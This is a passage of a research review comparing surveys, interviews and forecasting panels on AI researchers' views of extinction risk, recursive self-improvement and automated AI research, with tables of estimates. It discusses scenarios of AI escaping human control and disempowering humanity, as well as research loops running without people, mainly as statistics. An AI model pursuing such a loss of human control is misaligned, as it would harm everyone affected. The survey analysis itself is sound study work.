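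### One worry per person

The 3% figure comes from a University College London survey by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They invited 99,516 people who had posted AI preprints between 2020 and early 2024, and the survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. This group is broader than the AI Impacts sample because it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

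The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. It analysed 4,260 responses, from about 4% of those invited, which explains the lower rate that Grace quotes. Participants received no payment, so interest in the subject probably influenced who replied more than it did for AI Impacts.

The open question drew 3,718 answers. The team sorted them by hand into 51 categories, and could put one answer in up to three.

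| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The share for existential risk depends on how the categories are divided. AI Impacts combines extinction with disempowerment, but this survey counts disempowerment separately, along with alignment and control, advanced AI, and general fears about safety. Together with existential risk, these categories make up between 4% and 12% of answers, depending on how many answers fell into more than one category. At the upper end, the combined group would be larger than malicious use. O'Donovan and colleagues do combine four categories about how people use AI, into a cluster of nearly 25%.

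Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure is incomplete because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. About the same share of researchers in universities and industry named existential risk. She still concludes that such fears were a small part of the whole, which is true even if all five categories are counted.

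The 3% is compatible with almost any median on the Extinction questions, including 5% or 10%. If 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10%, but 97 of them worry more about deepfakes, the median is 10% and 3% name existential risk. If the same three name it but the other 97 think extinction or disempowerment is impossible, the share is still 3% but the median is zero.

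Extinction would be so much worse than misinformation that someone who really believed in a 10% chance of it might be expected to worry about it most. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, half a year after the London survey, 51% gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Most researchers seem less worried about the danger than their estimates would lead one to expect, which makes the estimates hard to interpret.

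One explanation, which the experiment with example odds also suggested, is that people have no number in mind until a questionnaire asks for one. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich makes a similar objection, that the AI Impacts questions prompt people to think about existential risk. Another explanation is that people worry less about dangers that are distant or that they can't influence. Many smokers, for example, know their risk of cancer and worry more about money. An open question therefore shows what is on researchers' minds, and a direct question can reveal an opinion they hold but rarely think about, but neither shows which probability is correct.

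O'Donovan and colleagues also argue, more broadly, that the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as if they had special access to the future, hides their uncertainty, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The first criticism has some force, since Grace herself accepts that the forecasts are rough. The last is less fair, because AI Impacts also asks respondents how much concern various scenarios deserve. False information came top in 2023 and ranks near the top in the London survey, so the two surveys have similar results on everyday harms.

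The London team also goes too far when it concludes that researchers see AI as "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence. 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, though the questionnaire didn't define AGI. Among those who thought it inevitable, only 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Researchers can evidently expect very capable machines and still worry mainly about other things.

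In a separate question, 87% said that the benefits of AI outweigh or equal the risks, and 9% said that the risks are greater. This looks more optimistic than the AI Impacts results, but the question was about AI in general, not HLMI. Combining "outweigh" with "equal" also hides how many people were undecided.

A survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, separates these groups better. Of 2,352 AI scientists, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, and 21% were simply positive. The 41% result resembles the AI Impacts finding that most respondents give some chance to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome.

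### One country over twenty years

In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center found that 56% of the 1,013 AI experts it surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the experts were more optimistic than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation.

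The question covers one country, a fixed period and whatever AI exists during that period. A researcher could truthfully answer "positive" while expecting AI to improve medicine for two decades and then cause a disaster in 2060, or to enrich the United States at the expense of other countries.

The 56% is a share of people, so it isn't directly comparable to the 52% average probability that conference authors gave to good outcomes in 2023. If every expert put the chance of a good effect at 52% and picked the likelier answer, 100% would choose "positive". The closest AI Impacts figure is the 68% of respondents who gave good outcomes more total probability than bad ones, though that figure is about HLMI and the long run.

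### Two small polls by news organisations

The Cybernews poll of October 2026 is the only one of these surveys that asked whether AI can already improve itself. Of its 103 respondents, 26.2% said that recursive self-improvement exists, and another 21.4% expected it within two years. Three people (2.9%) said it would never happen.

As Playtech reports the definition, recursive self-improvement means that a system helps create a better version of itself, which can continue the process with little human intervention. The definition doesn't specify a speed, so a program that rewrites its own code and gets slightly better each month could qualify. The 26.2% therefore can't be read as the share of researchers who think an intelligence explosion has begun. Slightly fewer people (22.3%) said AGI exists, so at least a few must think AI can improve itself without having reached human level.

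Superintelligence seemed further away than AGI to respondents. Only 5.9% said it already exists. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that 69.6% thought superintelligence would require a technological breakthrough, compared with 52.4% for AGI. If a breakthrough is needed, repeatedly using AI to refine current methods may not be enough for a fast takeoff, unless AI systems find the breakthrough themselves.

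Of those polled, 48.5% expected the long-run effect on humanity to be very or fairly good, 19.4% somewhat negative and 9.7% extremely negative. According to Alliancy, more than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or more. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 41% gave at least that chance on the 100-year version of the Extinction question. In the poll, 30.4% said it was "very" plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% said "somewhat". These answers have the same weakness as those of the language researchers, and "a major risk" is vague.

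Even if the 103 people were a random sample, the true share could be from about 18% to 35% for those who think self-improvement exists, and from about 39% to 58% for those who expect a good long-run effect.

The respondents may be far from a random sample. Participants had to have published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning, and preprints counted. Playtech doesn't give a response rate or say how Cybernews found them, so readers can't estimate who is missing. The poll also ran during weeks of news about AI dangers, including the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. People with strong feelings about that news had more reason to reply, and a news site has more reason than a research group to choose questions that make headlines. The poll suggests that some researchers think self-improvement has begun, but it is weak evidence of how many do.

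The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet surveyed even fewer people but defined the risk more carefully. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts for the risk that, before 2050, advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. The wording is close to that of AI Impacts, but the deadline is much earlier than in the 100-year version.

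The highest answers, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg. Other respondents thought the risk was low, and some said that nobody knows enough to give a figure. In a group of 50, three answers of 70% add more than four points to the mean, so a few like-minded colleagues can noticeably change it. An average would also leave out everyone who declined to give a number, although their view may be the most defensible.

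| Survey | People | What they judged | Result | Closest AI Impacts result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 responses from four groups | HLMI: most professions, at least as well as a typical human | Superintelligence: 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 (medians). Bad outcomes: 31% (mean) | 2016: 10% and 50% on the Superiority question; 23% for bad outcomes |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 373 conference authors | HLMI: over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid human (some saw the AI Impacts definition) | Score of 0.59 on a scale from −2 to +2 | 2016: 0.52 |
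| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 480 language-processing researchers | Whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century | 36% agreed | None |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 3,718 answers from AI researchers | Their one main worry about AI, in their own words | 3.4% named existential risk | None |
| Pew Research Center, published 2025 | 1,013 AI experts | Effect of AI on the United States over 20 years | 56% positive | 2023: 68% thought good outcomes of HLMI likelier than bad |
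| Cybernews, 2026 | 103 researchers | Self-improvement with little human intervention; long-run effect on humanity | 26.2% said it exists; 48.5% expected a good effect | None for self-improvement; 2023: 68%, as above |
| Svenska Dagbladet | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Extinction or permanent loss of control before 2050 | From low to 60–80%; some gave no figure | 2023: median of 5% within 100 years |

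## Interviews with researchers about automated AI research

Interviews can reveal the reasons behind researchers' forecasts. Of two researchers who both put the chance of an intelligence explosion at 30%, one may expect a shortage of chips while the other thinks machines lack scientific judgement. In the largest of three interview studies on automated AI research, 20 of 25 researchers ranked such automation among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 16 voiced doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 did both.

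Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report that study in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, defined in the study as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, including five PhD students. Three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

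The team found seven participants through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement and eight through conference workshops, including one on self-improving models. The other ten came through referrals and professional contacts, some made in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which trains AI safety researchers and also funded the study. All three methods were more likely to reach people who had already thought about automated research. The team asked participants to suggest colleagues who disagreed with them, which should have brought in some sceptics, but probably few people who had never considered the question. The 20 of 25 therefore can't be generalised to 80% of AI researchers, and the team makes no claim about a consensus.

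### What the interviewers asked

The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, which then does the same faster and better, until the process sustains itself without people. The paper gives two versions of this definition, one with "exponential growth" in capabilities and the other with "explosive growth" beyond human comprehension. These differ because exponential growth can continue at a steady rate.

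Neither version specifies a speed, whereas the Argument question in the AI Impacts survey describes an acceleration of more than tenfold in less than five years. Someone who expects the loop to take thirty years could accept the interviewers' definition and still reject that argument.

Automated AI research was also loosely defined, as AI systems that "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. Some participants may have been rating the risk of a very good coding assistant, and others the risk of a fully automated laboratory.

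The interviewers may also have influenced the answers. Before raising the intelligence explosion, they asked about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research takes AI from roughly human level to superintelligence within a year, and they described it to anyone who didn't know it. Later they asked whether automated research would amplify other risks. In 18 transcripts, participants said it would, which made this the most common concern in the study. The question had suggested this concern, though some participants might have raised it unprompted. In 17 transcripts, participants worried that institutions and human understanding would fall behind, and in six, they worried that whoever automated research first would gain a lasting lead.

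### The expected path

Seventeen participants described roughly the same three stages:

1. AI tools make researchers faster, but people still have to supervise the work.
2. AI systems handle parts of a research project by themselves while people set the direction.
3. AI systems carry out complete research cycles.

The boundary between the first two stages is vague. The paper illustrates both with quotations from the same company researcher, who imagined a coding tool that made them five times faster in one and three to five times faster in the other. The third stage is the one that could start a feedback loop. A professor predicted that people would be the bottleneck by then and that companies would do all they could to remove them.

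Participants disagreed about what would follow, though very few called recursive improvement impossible. The paper says in one place that two people clearly dismissed it and in another that all but one acknowledged the possibility. In a later essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) writes that the interviewees don't disagree about whether it is possible. Accepting that it is possible doesn't mean thinking it likely, however. According to Field, the real dispute is about the word "recursive", since participants accepted that AI can improve AI development, but many doubted that the improvements would compound into a runaway process.

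The count of 16 doubters includes anyone who expressed such a doubt at some point in the interview, so a firm sceptic counts the same as a believer who mentioned one obstacle. Field was also the only person who sorted the transcripts into themes, so it is unknown how many of them another reader would have put under the same heading.

### Reasons for doubt and reasons for belief

Limited computing power came up in 11 interviews, more than any other constraint. Some participants saw it as an engineering problem that more chips would solve, and others as a physical barrier to explosive growth. Five participants named data as a constraint. One company researcher thought that data limited how far self-improvement could go, and saw no other limit.

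Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and both optimists and sceptics often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was checking ideas, because AI systems can already produce plenty of them. A PhD student said that learning to pick out good ideas might be hard because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, while machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical. The student added that even experts with decades of experience struggle to identify the valuable ideas, so there are no reliable labels to train a model on.

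The same student doubted that AI would have revolutionary ideas but still expected it to find significantly more efficient ways of training models within one or two years. One professor described much of AI research as a gigantic search through design choices and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. AI might accelerate its own development without revolutionary ideas if enough small improvements can keep the feedback loop going.

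Believers also relied on AI's steady progress at coding. Field reports that 12 of the 21 people who clearly addressed the question expected current trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. One company researcher assumed that the length of the software tasks AI can complete would keep doubling every four months, and thought it would reach 40 hours of human work after about five more doublings, which would take about 20 months.

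That researcher's case for acceleration depended on whether a model can judge its own answers. Until recently, they said, models couldn't even rank them. Once models can do this well, human time no longer limits improvement, because a person doesn't have to check each step. Sceptics and believers thus agree that judgement is crucial, but they mean different kinds. A program can test in seconds whether code runs, while the value of a new research direction may take years to become clear.

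### How much partial automation would help

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) describes interviews that the research institute Epoch AI conducted with eight AI researchers and engineers. Two expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions within five years. Four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only a modest effect on research. All eight thought automation in that period would mainly involve coding and debugging, rather than creating hypotheses or analysing results.

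The most optimistic pair now seem the most accurate. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that some research staff at leading companies already delegate all their coding to AI.

Even so, automating the coding need not make research many times faster. Some of Owen's participants suggested that agents able to implement well-defined experiments and fix difficult bugs might take over half of their working hours. If those hours fell to zero and the rest of the work took as long as before, research would go twice as fast. In general, if AI does its share of the work instantly:

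greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the work that AI can't speed up

To reach the tenfold acceleration in the Argument question, AI would have to remove 90% of the work, including much of the planning and interpretation that researchers consider hardest to automate.

The formula is a version of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) list it among four models of automated research in *When AI Builds AI*, their report on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Experts from companies, universities, government and civil society took part, and many of their arguments turned out to rest on different models:

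- **Explosion:** each advance lets AI automate more of the work, including tasks that were bottlenecks before, so progress keeps accelerating.
- **Fizzle:** AI automates more and more of the work, but each further advance costs so much that capabilities level off.
- **Amdahl's law:** some tasks resist automation and hold back everything else.
- **Expanding pie:** progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

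Owen's two pessimists also objected that automated coding may not save much useful effort. One argued that writing the code for a new experiment teaches researchers which decisions they have made, and that they need this knowledge when something goes wrong. On this view, a researcher who delegates the coding loses some of the understanding that leads to the next hypothesis. The objection is weaker for a system that also does the thinking, because the system that wrote the code could then interpret the results.

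### Estimates with 900 times the labour

In March 2024, Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson asked five current and former company researchers a more extreme question. They described a company in which 30 digital copies replace each employee, each copy as able as the original but thinking 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much research labour, while its computing power for experiments would grow at the usual rate. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports the researchers' estimates.

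| Researcher | Progress at today's pace | Time needed in the scenario | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 10 years | 4–5 years | 2–2.5 times |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 1.5 years | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 years | 3–4 years | 2.5–3.3 times |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 times |
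| 5 | 10 years | 1–2 years | 5–10 times |

Forethought summarises these estimates as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times, though the lowest is 1.5. Only one researcher expected 900 times the labour to produce more than the tenfold acceleration in the Argument question. The interviewers found all five researchers through their own professional networks and believe they best represent those who expect fairly quick progress, which makes the low estimates striking.

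Four of the five interviewees also predicted a smaller speedup than the survey answers about research effort imply. In 2022, the median answer in AI Impacts' survey implied that each doubling of effort makes progress about 1.33 times as fast. At that rate, 900 times the effort would make progress about 17 times as fast.

Researchers 1 and 4 disagreed about whether progress would accelerate. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to come ten times as fast as today, but the next seven years' worth to take around three years, about twice today's pace. Researcher 1 expected a slow start and then a gradual acceleration, and only this pattern resembles a feedback loop. However, the scenario assumes that the copies stay at human level, so the estimates may leave out the main source of an explosion, which is that better research produces better researchers.

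Most of the five researchers named the time and computing power that experiments need as the main constraint. They disagreed most about how much it would help to allocate staff and computing power better. Researcher 5 thought this would speed up a whole project by 5%, while Researcher 3 thought it could make one 10 to 100 times as fast. They also disagreed about how far small experiments could replace large ones. Researcher 1 thought that using small experiments wherever possible would speed up experimental work by 5%, while Researcher 3 thought it would make it ten times as fast. Small experiments can mislead, however. One interviewee gave the example of training a language model on human feedback, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2.

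More recent evidence hasn't settled this. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available suggest that better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as frontier training runs grow. They don't know whether experiments do need that much more, because researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests.

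### Company and university researchers

In the 2025 interviews, most company researchers saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. All participants at frontier companies said they and their colleagues regularly discussed recursive improvement. Several academics had given it little thought, and one PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all.

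The participants had several explanations:

- **Direct experience.** Company staff have watched their own models improve and have seen earlier predictions of a slowdown fail.
- **Selection.** People who believe in rapid progress leave universities to work at these companies.
- **Incentives.** Companies depend on investors, which rewards exaggeration.
- **Academic scepticism.** Decades of broken promises have made academics wary of bold claims, and peer review rewards criticism. One student said that raising the subject at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

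If experience explains the split, outsiders have reason to give company researchers' views extra weight. Selection or incentives would produce the same pattern of answers without giving outsiders that reason. Former company researchers provide a rough test, because they have had the experience but may have less to gain from optimism. The four in the study had mixed views, which is slight evidence against experience being the whole explanation, though some may have left because they already had doubts.

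Field and colleagues' method of classifying people's positions may have exaggerated the split. For the charts that compare groups, they used Anthropic's model Claude to read each transcript and choose a category. Their published example prompt also includes the type of organisation the person works for. If Claude associated company researchers with confidence, it might have classified their ambiguous answers accordingly. One of the charts covers how seriously participants took the risk, so the figure of 20 out of 25 may also depend on Claude's classifications, but participants' comments about their workplace culture do not.

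Both groups include clear exceptions. The professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one frontier company researcher expected gradual change that people would see coming. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he said that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). According to the same article, more than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That result fits the academic scepticism in the interviews, but it does not show whether other approaches could produce an explosion.

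Chan's co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and the academics Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. They argue that an intelligence explosion is possible and deserves urgent preparation. The obstacles they discuss, including scarce computing power, limited data and tasks that are hard to automate, are largely the ones the interviewees raised a year earlier.

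Field also reports that 1,224 employees of frontier companies have since signed a statement that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". The belief therefore extends well beyond the few who gave interviews, but the signatures don't show what share of employees hold it, because those who disagreed had no opposing statement to sign.

If the split is real, the AI Impacts survey probably gives too little weight to the view of frontier company staff, whom it under-represents. The survey's industry respondents as a whole differed little from the rest on the Value and Extinction questions, so the split may be only about the chance of an explosion, or may exist only at the companies trying to automate research.

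Differences between countries are even less certain. A professor in China told Field and colleagues that people there don't think an intelligence explosion is possible and that Chinese companies focus on practical applications. Yet in the AI Impacts survey, researchers who studied in Asia gave earlier dates for HLMI. These findings can both be true, since a person may expect capable machines soon without expecting an intelligence explosion.

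More evidence may not settle the disagreement between people who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress. Toner and colleagues found that both groups at the workshop could explain away facts that seemed to count against their view. For example, AI systems at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress attributed it to a shortage of suitable software tools. When AI automates more research tasks, the fast-progress group expects this to speed up automation of the rest, while the slow-progress group concludes that the easy tasks came first.

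Some participants in the 2025 interviews said what would change their minds. A researcher at a large technology company wanted to see models get better at judging machine-learning ideas, especially in areas whose papers were not in their training data. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems are already more accurate than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. That meets part of the researcher's condition, but judging ideas in unfamiliar areas is harder.

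## Forecasting panels and the record of earlier predictions

The median forecast from a panel of more than 300 experts is that AGI will arrive around 2050, if it arrives this century. The panel has underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. Those errors are a reason to doubt its dates, but they are much weaker evidence about whether an intelligence explosion would follow human-level AI.

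### How a panel differs from a survey

AI Impacts recruits a new sample for each round and can't check most of the answers for decades. A forecasting panel keeps the same members, repeats some questions, collects written reasons and scores the answers once the outcomes are known. Changes in its forecasts therefore can't come from recruiting a new sample, though they can come from members dropping out.

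The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans monthly surveys for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts in the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. More than half are not technical researchers, but the four groups gave similar forecasts. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

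Experts spend a median of 44 minutes on five or six questions. They earn $2,000 for a full year, and accurate forecasters can win prizes. The scoring rules reward people for stating what they really believe. A common rule of this kind is the Brier score:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% and says so can expect a penalty of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she states 10% or 50% instead, her expected penalty rises to 0.25. AI Impacts pays its respondents the same whatever they answer, so they have no such reason to be careful. But scoring gives forecasters only a weak incentive when events are distant, because nobody can pay out in 2026 on a forecast about 2100.

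LEAP also provides direct evidence of participation bias. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 14% of the experts selected but 28% of those who responded. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those selected but only 8% of those who responded. When Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the original selection, the main results hardly changed, which is mildly reassuring about the AI Impacts survey too. However, reweighting can't correct for differences in who responds within a group, for example if worried laboratory staff reply more often than less worried colleagues.

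### The question about slow, moderate and rapid progress

In the first LEAP survey, panellists read descriptions of three possible worlds at the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, but it rarely solves difficult problems in a new way. With moderate progress, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person up to five days, and it helps laboratories make rapid but not revolutionary advances. With rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best human minds, and autonomous AI researchers compress years of research into days, weeks or months.

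Experts predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each of three scenarios when the institute polls them in December 2030. On average, they gave 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate. Murphy and colleagues first reported the 23% as the chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. Critics objected in November 2025 that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win.

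The two are related. A panellist who answers with the share she expects on average should calculate it like this:

expected share = chance of rapid progress × share who choose "rapid" if it happens + chance of no rapid progress × share who choose "rapid" anyway

An answer of 23% is therefore compatible with very different beliefs, depending on how far she expects the panel to agree in 2030.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Chance of rapid progress implied by 23% |
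|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 20% | 8% |
| 50% | 0% | 46% |

Only the first row makes the original report correct. Some panellists may also have given the most likely share rather than the average. A person who was 80% sure that everyone would choose "slow" could then write 0% for "rapid" while thinking it had a 20% chance. Others may have ignored the wording and given their own probabilities.

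By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the text, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The unusual wording was meant to let the institute score the answers against a vote in 2030, but it also makes the answers depend on who votes. Panellists read that 40% of the panel were computer scientists, but the final share was 22%.

Critics also objected that even the slow scenario involves a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Someone who expects less progress has to choose "slow" as the closest match. In their summary, Murphy and colleagues describe slow progress as a plateau "at close-to-current levels", which is hard to reconcile with a scenario that includes such robots.

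### AGI dates and catastrophe in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted in April and May 2026. The survey defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system still counts as AGI if it costs up to five times as much as the human labour. HLMI must be cheaper than people and must also do physical work, so in those respects AGI should come first.

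The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert put the chance of it happening by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50%, and by 2065 at 75%. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but their median date was 2047.

The date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century, which has a median probability of 80%. If one person held all the median views, their overall chance by 2050 would be 0.80 × 50% = 40%. Their overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional chance reached 62.5%, which is around 2057 if we take the midpoint between the 50% and 75% dates. AI Impacts' pooled date for HLMI, a harder target, was 2042 in its 2024 round. LEAP's date may be later partly because its question is about when a majority will *agree* that AGI exists, which could be years after the first system qualifies.

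The panel also answered a question repeated from 2025 about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. Experts gave an average chance of 35% to a "technology of the century" such as electricity, 24% to a technology of the millennium such as agriculture, and 11% to a change comparable to the rise of humans. Among experts who took both surveys, the average expected impact rose by 0.20 levels on this scale. The change is small, but it is better evidence of changing opinion than a comparison of two AI Impacts rounds because the same people answered twice.

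On whether AI will be good or bad, 57.5% of experts expected a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, close to Pew's 56% among AI experts. A month later the panel considered disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and has these median expert forecasts for one that AI directly causes:

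| Progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%.

These forecasts can't be compared directly with the 5% median on the 100-year version of the Extinction question, because that question covers permanent disempowerment but not mass deaths from which humanity recovers. The 23% and 28% from the scenario question are expected shares of votes, so they can't be used as weights to combine the two rows into one overall forecast.

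Experts associate faster progress with greater danger. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

### The 2022 tournament

LEAP followed the same institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that 169 forecasters (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) worked through four stages over four months. Later posts by the institute instead give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that helped others forecast better.

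They still disagreed. In *Forecasting Existential Risks*, Karger and colleagues reported that AI specialists gave a median chance of 3% to human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and superforecasters 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and about 2%. The groups also differed on when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
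|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27–32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12–15) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI specialists only (5) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Few experts answered this question, so their figures are rough. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. On LEAP, superforecasters now give slightly earlier AGI dates than experts. The definitions of AGI differ, but superforecasters probably now expect it much sooner than they did in 2022.

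The two groups' disagreement about catastrophe could narrow if one group proved more accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had been settled, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute lists as an open question whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term existential risks. In a project after the tournament with 22 people chosen because they disagreed, the worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

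Neither project seems to have asked panellists how likely an intelligence explosion is. LEAP came closest in late 2025, with a survey on how AI might speed up its own development. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts of indirect signs: scores on a coding test, the hiring of junior staff, company value per employee and the capacity of data centres. A panellist could expect all of these to rise because of heavy investment, without any feedback loop. The rapid scenario includes a huge acceleration of research, but combines it with prize-winning novels and robots that can fix plumbing.

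### Milestones from the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts also asks when AI will be able to do narrower tasks, and some of the answers can now be checked against events. The table lists five of these tasks, with the year by which the pooled forecast gave AI an even chance of being able to do each one.

| Milestone | Round | Even chance by | State in October 2026 | Independently verified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
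| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 2016 | About 2022 | Missed the date | No successful demonstration by 2022 to verify |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | Reached years early | Widely observed, but not under the survey's exact conditions |
| Download and fine-tune a large language model | 2023 | 2028 | Probably reached | Partly, through a benchmark |
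| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 2023 | 2042 | Not shown | Two tests, both failed |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2023 | 2045 | Claimed in part | Partly, by computer-checked proofs |

**Fine-tuning a model** means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, includes fine-tuning a small language model. Epoch AI reports a best score of 1.13 at the end of 2025, where 1 is the level set by human experts. That score is an average over five of the seven problems, so it doesn't prove success at fine-tuning.

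The best independent evidence on whether AI can write a research paper is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026). Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS papers. They did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim rests on the company's own measurements, and people still set the research priorities. According to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026), more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. AI seems close to handling the engineering for a paper, but its ability to do the research remains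 unproven.

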